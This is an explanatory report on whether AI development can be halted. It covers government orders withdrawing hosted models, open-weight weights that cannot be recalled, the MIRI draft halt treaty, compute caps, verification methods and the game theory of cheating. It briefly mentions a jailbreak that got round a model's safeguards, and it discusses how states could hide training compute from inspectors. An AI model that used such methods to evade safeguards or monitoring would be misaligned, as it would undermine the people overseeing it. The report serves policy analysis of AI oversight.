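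Police feel some of that pressure, because they believe facial recognition helps them find suspects. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first big American city to forbid its police and other departments to use it. Within months the city had to amend its rule, because iPhones it had issued to staff unlocked by recognising the owner's face. Boston and Portland, Oregon, also banned their departments from using the technology, and Portland banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, then allowed it for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia almost entirely barred local police from using it in 2021, then allowed it under conditions a year later.

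Officers also found ways round the bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had relied on alerts from a private network of cameras, although the city's loosened rule did not allow this kind of live tracking. A city ban does not stop the product being sold or neighbouring police using it, so officers may be able to evade the ban just by phoning another force. But the Post found only a handful of such requests from San Francisco, far fewer than a large force with its own system would probably make, so a ban can greatly reduce a use without ending it.

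### Hosted models and downloaded weights

When somebody asks ChatGPT or Claude a question, the company's chips run the model in a data centre and send back an answer. The customer never holds the model's weights (its trained parameters), so the company can stop serving one customer, one country or everyone, and a government with authority over the company can order it to do so. Napster's users likewise all depended on one company's servers.

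The weights of an open-weight model are a file, which may fit on a laptop or fill a large disk. A downloaded copy runs without any contact with the developer, who therefore cannot disable it. The developer can delete the original, change the licence for later versions and ask websites to remove their copies, but none of this affects a copy on a private disk. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and any safeguards the developer adds later apply only to later versions.

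In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on BitTorrent, one of the file-sharing systems that spread after Napster closed. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

Governments can still make released models harder to use. The largest models need several expensive chips, so many customers run them through cloud companies, and a government could order those companies to stop offering them. It could also ban banks, hospitals or its own contractors from using a particular model. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models elsewhere.

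Old open-weight models usually matter less over time because better ones replace them. Few people now have a reason to run the original 2023 LLaMA models, for example. A halt would weaken this effect. If nobody trained stronger models, the best weights already released would stay close to the frontier, and any dangerous abilities they had would remain available.

### Hosted models that somebody switched off

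Italy had acted against ChatGPT two years before it acted against DeepSeek. At the end of March 2023 the same authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because the company had shown no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of their data.

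In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while ChatGPT was blocked in Italy. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks. The authority won the changes to the product that it wanted. The order would have been a weak way to keep Italians away from chatbots, because ChatGPT kept running everywhere else.

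A company can withdraw a model worldwide, but its customers may object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a newer and stronger model, on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its account only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

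The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a state can take a frontier model offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers regained Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

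Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and replied that the software flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. If so, the order removed a product but very little capability. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every company would in effect halt all new releases of frontier models. Anthropic meant this as a criticism, but the warning also suggests that a government could halt releases by letter if the leading companies were on its territory.

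The order relied on export controls, the same kind of law that had failed to contain encryption. Those controls could not bring back PGP because people abroad already had copies. Fable 5 went offline at once under the order because its users had access to the model but no copies of it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

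The withdrawal was easy in other respects. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier, so few customers had probably rebuilt their work around it, and customers could go back to the company's older models. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models. It also did not affect Chinese developers, who according to Axios were still releasing open-weight models that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

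School districts have tried to stop AI use in schools, though the products remain available elsewhere. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban that May. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the city announced a new ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. These bans are too recent to judge. Schools can control their own lessons and devices, but many pupils have phones, and companies now build AI into search engines and word processors, so students may still use AI for homework even if a district keeps it out of the classroom.

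### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

Removing AI is harder once an organisation has built its work around it, as the US armed forces had done with Claude when the government decided to remove it in February 2026. The decision followed a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Before the decision, a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the government might end the partnership but would need "an orderly replacement".

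On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). But WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that he also gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems, but said in the same announcement that it would keep serving his department for the time being.

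Less than 24 hours later, US forces reportedly used Claude as they began operations against Iran. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, sees this as a sign of how widely Claude had spread through military work. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, writes that the model was deeply embedded in targeting and that the ban did not prevent its use. The phase-out allowed continued use, though, so commanders were not defying the president. But they chose to begin a war with software that their own government had just called a security risk, which suggests that they had no equally good replacement ready. Outsiders cannot tell how much the targeting depended on Claude, because the details are secret.

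Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, began the removal with a memo dated 6 March. CBS News reported that she told commanders to take Anthropic's products out of key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using them on Pentagon work. The order does not prove that Claude was running in all of these systems. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that Davies could grant exemptions where "no viable alternative exists", but a unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

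On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in the March memo on 2 September. A second memo, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first but omitted the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

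By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence software that Palantir runs for the military, had moved months earlier. Michael was speaking for one side of a lawsuit, and he did not say whether his 90% counted systems, users or tasks. If the estimate is roughly right, the Pentagon moved most of the work off a deeply embedded model in about seven months, during which it fought a war.

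On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the government's wider campaign against Anthropic but confirmed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of the company under another law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

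The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, so it removed a supplier but kept using AI. Michael said that soldiers liked the new models better, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who made it. The Pentagon's AI strategy calls for frontier models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, as Ariga notes, and this requires systems in which one model can easily replace another. That should make the next supplier easier to remove, but removing AI altogether is likely to become harder because, according to Sullivan, the strategy also threatens the funding of exercises and experiments that use too little AI.

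This is an example of lock-in, the growing difficulty of changing a technology or its rules once institutions depend on it. Sullivan argues that armed forces are especially likely to adopt AI quickly because they fear falling behind an enemy, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the loss when a system fails, and secrecy hides the failures from people who might object. The same conditions would discourage a general from giving AI up, whereas a hospital could drop a faulty program without fear of giving an enemy an advantage.

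The dispute may also encourage governments to prefer models that nobody can switch off. The appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A supplier can withdraw a model only while it still controls it, but an army that fears losing its software during a war has good reason to want its own copy.

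### Chinese models inside American companies

Many American companies already use such copies of Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that US businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and said removing the models later would take years, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

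That estimate is plausible, although it is much longer than the seven months the Pentagon needed and the chairs were arguing for early action. The Pentagon knew which supplier it wanted to remove and could give orders to its own units and contractors. But nobody keeps a list of all the companies that have downloaded a given model, and a company that has retrained one on its own data may have to repeat that work with a replacement. It may also have sold the result to customers who don't know which model it is built on.

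The chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models to compete with them. They did not propose recalling the Chinese models, which would be impossible. Their plan would stop some uses and offer companies a substitute, much as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. It would also lead to the release of more models that their developers could never withdraw.

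### Can people forget how to build a technology?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that people could, in a limited sense, uninvent the atomic bomb. People who think technology cannot be stopped often say this is impossible. The paper's argument depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and send to a stranger, and tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and perhaps cannot. People acquire tacit knowledge by working beside those who already have it. If designing bombs depends on tacit knowledge, and designers stop work without training successors, that knowledge is lost when they die. A later government would have the textbooks but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

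MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because he thought the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

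The United States later lost some of this skill by accident. Around 2000 it began to refurbish an old warhead and needed more of a classified material called Fogbank. It had kept few records of how to make the material, and most of the people who knew had retired or left. Engineers spent years recovering the process, partly because the original had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had understood. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, who argues that weapons design can be very hard to relearn after a long absence.

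In the 1960s, however, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public sources. Within about three years they had produced a design that experts thought would work, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. But they never had to make plutonium or enriched uranium or build the weapon, and much of the unwritten skill lies in building. Tacit knowledge is only one of the barriers to a bomb, and the history of proliferation does not show clearly how much of the delay it causes. The Fogbank engineers did eventually succeed, which suggests that a rich state that forgot how to make a weapon would lose years but could recover the knowledge.

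Part of this argument applies to AI. Training a frontier model takes skill that its builders have not fully written down, such as judging which data to discard, working out why a training run is failing and keeping many thousands of chips working together. Relatively few people have done this at the largest scale. If every company stopped for twenty years, many of these people would retire or forget what they knew, and their successors would have to learn by trial and error. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that lasting disarmament requires dismantling the whole system of materials, skills and institutions behind nuclear weapons, as well as the meaning people attach to them. For AI, that system would include the chips and data centres needed for future training.

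The argument fails for models that already exist. Someone who knows nothing about training can copy a model's weights in hours and use them, whereas a state that has forgotten how to make bombs cannot get a new one by copying an old one. Running the copied model takes some technical skill, but thousands of engineers have that skill and public instructions explain how to do it.

Weights also weaken the theory's assumption that tacit knowledge has to pass from person to person. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and that people therefore cannot effectively store or transfer by entirely impersonal means. But an AI model learns from examples to do things that nobody has reduced to rules, such as recognising a face or judging whether a paragraph reads well, and its developer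 can store the result as a file and copy it. Some tacit skills can now be transferred this way, including part of the skill of building AI, since models already do a growing share of the work on their successors. If every engineer who had trained a frontier model retired during a long halt, people who wanted to restart development could still use the saved models for help.

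## What would it take to halt further AI development, and could a halt be checked?

Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, but stronger models still have to be trained. Training them takes large numbers of specialised chips, which cannot be copied like files, so the most detailed proposals for a halt begin with compute.

### Why a halt would start with chips

AI models improve because developers use more compute, more or better data, and better algorithms, the methods that turn data and compute into a trained model. Data and algorithms are information, so an engineer can carry them abroad on a memory stick. Compute depends on advanced chips, which come from a few factories.

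*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how narrow the supply chain for AI chips is. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory the chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but for now a few inspectors at a few plants could count most new AI chips as they leave.

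Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. One H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Such a site needs a substation, transmission lines and heavy cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

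Training a frontier model also requires very fast connections among thousands of chips. Developers split the data among the chips, which must keep exchanging the corrections they calculate for the model's parameters. Running a finished model, or inference, needs only dozens to a few hundred closely linked chips. With today's methods, a government could not easily spread a secret training run across many small computer rooms, and inspectors can look for the physical differences between training and inference clusters.

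Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this dependence on one supply chain gives people who want restraint significant leverage. That dependence is the best reason to think a halt may be technically possible.

A limit on compute still leaves gaps. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer chips. Engineers are also learning to train one model across distant sites, so developers could combine clusters that are each too small to attract attention. Existing models would also remain usable. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models, many of them open-weight, had already exceeded their proposed limit by mid-2025.

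### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It is a ban on the path to superintelligence because it has no end date. The United States and China would lead it and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus.

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform.

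| Operations in the training run | What a developer may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Train without asking anyone |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Train only after submitting the code and data, using approved techniques, and getting written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Not train, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
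| More than 10²³, on a model that existed before the agreement | Not train |

The limit on training compute is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent computing power in other chips, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had watched them being destroyed.

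The number 16 comes from a calculation that, at realistic speeds, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Knowing where a big data centre is would therefore be of little use unless inspectors could also continuously monitor what it was computing.

Inspectors would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Most AI chips sit in relatively few buildings, so the early steps would cover most of them. However, the two-year schedule does not match the 120 days in the treaty text. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses, and they are probably least sure about finding the small clusters.

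They do not expect governments to sign all this at once. In the sequence they sketch, Washington and Beijing would start with a joint declaration and some information sharing, then move to confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential systems and advance notice of big training runs. Only then would the two governments test inspections and negotiate binding limits. Similar confidence-building has preceded other arms-control treaties, but it takes time, and the technology would keep improving in the meantime.

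The rule on surprise inspections would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own site, which is a serious weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the Executive Council had approved the visit by consensus. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Negotiators could copy that voting rule only if the new council had more than two members.

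### How a fixed cap loosens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continues, a model trained at the treaty's fixed cap of 10²⁴ operations *t* years after the agreement begins would be as capable as one that originally took 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ operations. After three years, the cap would allow models that once took 27 times as much computing.

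Hidden clusters benefit at the same rate. The table's last column shows how long 16 H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would take to train a model as capable as one trained at the cap on the first day.

| Years since the agreement began | A run at the cap now equals an original run of | Time 16 H100s need to match the original cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ operations | 2 years |
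| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 27 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |

To hold capability steady, negotiators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. In a little over four years it would fall to 10²² operations, a level at which the draft now allows unrestricted training. The clusters that inspectors had to find would shrink just as fast, until inspectors had to look for home computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

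The trend may not hold during a halt. It comes from years when anyone could do the research. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so rationing it might slow them down. But progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An inspectorate that adjusted its cap once a year would be badly unprepared for another such invention.

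A cap on compute alone therefore slows AI development unevenly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) accepts this and treats the cap as a way to limit progress without stopping it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more people can break the agreement and enforcement gets harder.

### Restricting research

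The MIRI draft would also ban some research, with the aim of closing this gap. Scientists could not work on methods that made general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to train them outside monitored sites, or on better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

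That condition is very hard to apply. A team that teaches a medical model to learn from fewer scans may have found a way for any model to learn from less data. The draft has an international office decide which research to prohibit, which to supervise, and when to change those boundaries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses the MIRI draft as its template, does not specify where the boundaries should be. That is reasonable in a paper about verification, but scientists who could be prosecuted would need to know which research is prohibited.

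Governments have restricted knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. Scher and colleagues also cite US export controls on encryption, but these are a weak example because strong encryption spread widely anyway.

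A research ban is more practical than it sounds because there are few experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Officials could interview these people, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to build frontier models. A large secret laboratory would have to hire from this group, and rival intelligence services would probably notice their absence. Scher and colleagues admit that a few theorists working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape attention.

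*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that few people have the necessary expertise and that researchers need compute to test their ideas, both of which make inspection easier. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, which could undo this advantage. Interviewing a few hundred experts achieves less if AI agents in a data centre can do their work.

The draft also assumes that models cannot yet substantially automate AI development. Once they can, Scher and colleagues wrote, an agreement would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025 they thought models were not obviously that capable, but Amodei's 2026 account of recursive self-improvement suggests that they now are. Enforcing a halt agreed today would therefore probably require checking what people ask existing models to do. Companies already screen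 requests for help with biological weapons, but nobody knows whether such screening would catch a government using its own model for forbidden research.

The usual reason for a halt is to give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, but Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of that work. He points out that a ban on all research with advanced models could therefore stop the safety research it was meant to allow time for. A looser rule would need inspectors who could tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, even though the two often use the same methods.

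### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of ways to check compliance. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means a method needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably complete in a year. Their lead times cover designing and introducing a method, and assume political commitment like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which are most useful for comparing methods.

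| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Rating and lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | Misses chips that nobody declared | High; under 1 year |
| Satellite and thermal images | Large buildings, power lines and waste heat | Cannot reliably tell AI from other computing | High; under 1 year |
| Spies, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites, false declarations, forbidden research | Depends on somebody talking | High; under 1 year |
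| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether the chips could join a large training run | Better methods of distributed training could defeat it | High; under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Whether the chips did what the operator reported | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Medium; 1–5 years |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | An owner who extracts the chip's secret key can fake them | High; 2–4 years |
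| Tamper-proof processor beside each chip | What the chip is computing; it can also block forbidden work | Has to withstand attack by a state | Medium; 2–5 years |

Governments could quickly start using the verification methods that depend on people and access. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras with existing equipment if the host country lets them in. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology, but they judge that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development.

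The slow connections are meant to prevent training while still allowing inference. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between them. Each group could go on answering users' questions because text can pass along a slow link, but the corrections that chips exchange during training are far too large. Inspectors would monitor the cables and would not need to read any code. However, the same limits could block services that produce images or video, and Scher and Thiergart warn that changes in how developers train models might make the limits useless.

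Inspectors would learn more by repeating declared work. An operator would save copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the data and settings. Inspectors would pick a few short stretches, run them again elsewhere and compare the results. They would then add up the hours accounted for and check whether enough remained for a forbidden run. This accounting is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. An operator who reports 10²⁵ operations may have legitimately performed 50% more, so a dishonest operator could hide forbidden work in the difference.

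These checks only cover chips that inspectors know about. A government that wanted to cheat would hide some, and experts are less sure those could be found. Scher and Thiergart were sceptical of searching for secret data centres, though they thought it might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues were more hopeful. They thought intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, were unsure about 1,000, and expected serious difficulty below 100. A cluster of 1,000 could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days, so even by the more hopeful estimate, a government might break the limit without being caught.

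Power use helps expose only the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters to make sure that nobody has secretly turned one into a big data centre, which would need about as much electricity. But a state might not use the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100 chips.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. That works well for new chips, but nobody has centrally tracked the millions of older ones that already exist. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite US export controls. Investigators could trace many of these through sales records, repair shops and informers, but they could not prove that they had found them all.

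New chips would also be a problem, even if every chip were registered. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that as compute grows during a pause, a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, which shortens the response window, the time other states have to act after cheating begins. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, but it doesn't specify a number.

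Devices on or beside the chips could eventually do much of the inspectors' work. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) reports on a small group of engineers developing technology for this purpose. Governments that wanted to keep the option of a halt could fund this work now without agreeing to one. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on making chips secure enough for remote monitoring, and still expected it to take two to five years.

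Until then, inspectors would need to enter data centres, and governments have good reason to object because these may hold a company's model weights, its customers' data or military plans. Scher and Thiergart think that in a tense future a government might guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could not take storage devices or data away from a training site, and sensitive facilities could rely more on automatic monitors and admit fewer foreigners. But this concession weakens checks at military data centres, which rivals would most want to inspect because they are an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

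### What a halt would give up

Under the MIRI draft, people would lose any benefits of better general-purpose models, a loss Scher and colleagues accept. They also concede that their plan would give up the US lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They answer that a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That warning is fair, but the danger arises only if developers learn to control superintelligence, and the same researchers think developers are not on track to do so.

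Carlsmith takes the risk to political freedom more seriously. An international body able to stop AI development everywhere would hold great power, and he worries that many versions of a halt would concentrate control over AI or give authoritarian states an advantage. He is rather pessimistic about regulation within countries, and more so about agreements between them. But he expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. He thinks even a limited or temporary halt could help a lot, and he calls more thorough success "a live possibility". He wants governments to start building the means to halt development, so that they can use them if the evidence of danger grows.

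That position fits the technical evidence better than a flat "impossible" does. Inspectors could fairly soon monitor the largest sites, where companies now train frontier models. Small clusters, algorithms and the use of existing models would be harder to check, and those gaps would matter more each year a halt lasted.

### How a halt would end

Most proposals explain how to start a halt in much more detail than how to end one. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including that researchers have solved safety problems reliably for years and that experts agree the methods work. They expect this could take decades. Finke examined nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found that none named a specific condition that would end the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave early.

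Finke's criteria for comparing possible conditions for ending a halt include whether they would track the real danger and whether everyone could tell when they had been met. These aims tend to conflict. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but AI may still be unsafe then. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but a good record with old models is weak evidence about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident on purpose.

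Progress in safety and in society's readiness for AI is the best indicator of the danger, but it is difficult to test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Under a treaty that relied on the first result, states would have lifted restrictions too soon.

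Finke recommends a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them by the end of the pause, they could extend it by two years or let it lapse. The pause would give governments time to learn before committing themselves, and a parliament would accept five years more readily than several decades.

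It would also reward delay, because a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, while its companies spent the last year preparing to train. The MIRI draft has the opposite bias, since either the United States or China could veto any loosening and keep the limits in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short.

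The two plans also differ on how a state could leave. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. If an outsider began building one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If that state then worked towards superintelligence, other members could use sabotage or military force against it. These terms would make leaving much harder, but they might also make governments less willing to join.

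## Would rival states keep to a halt?

A government could stay in an agreement to halt AI development and secretly resume the work, and a rival that feared this might cheat first. Whether states would keep to a halt depends on what each gains from restraint, what it could gain from a secret project, and how soon its rival would find out.

### The temptation to cheat

The economist Li Gan describes the problem as a game between two states, each of which can pause frontier AI development or race. A state gets 1 point if it survives and up to 4 more for control over what advanced AI makes possible. The two share control equally if both pause or both race, but a state that races alone takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys these gains is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. A state also loses 0.8 points if it races and 0.2 if it pauses.

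If both states pause, each can therefore expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 points. The table gives one state's payoff in each case.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The state races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each state scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and score 1.0, although each would have scored 2.5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

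Inspection can change the result. Suppose that a state restarts its own programme if it catches its rival cheating in time, so the rival gets only the 1.0 of an open race. If the chance of this is *p*, the expected value of cheating is 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), which falls below the 2.5 from keeping to the halt once *p* exceeds about 32%. Inspection could therefore deter cheating even if it missed two secret projects in three.

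The other state must also be willing to respond. In Gan's example it is, because restarting has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting has a payoff of 0.6. Real governments may hesitate. NIPP (2026), a paper from the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019, and a five-year delay would be far too long for AI.

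Even with good inspectors, a state that expects its rival to race should race too. Monitoring makes mutual restraint possible, but governments would still need some confidence that the other side intended to comply.

A government's temptation to cheat depends on what it believes about AI. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, a state would keep to the pause without inspectors if it thought that racing alone carried a risk of catastrophe above 34%, or that control of advanced AI was worth less than 2 points instead of 4. If both governments held either belief, they would not face a prisoner's dilemma.

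The current US administration seems to hold the beliefs that make agreement hardest. Trump highly values winning the AI race, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the fears about AI "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would cease to matter. Nobody has answered these questions well, and the answers largely determine how much a state would gain by cheating on a halt.

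### Why inspection can make a state less safe

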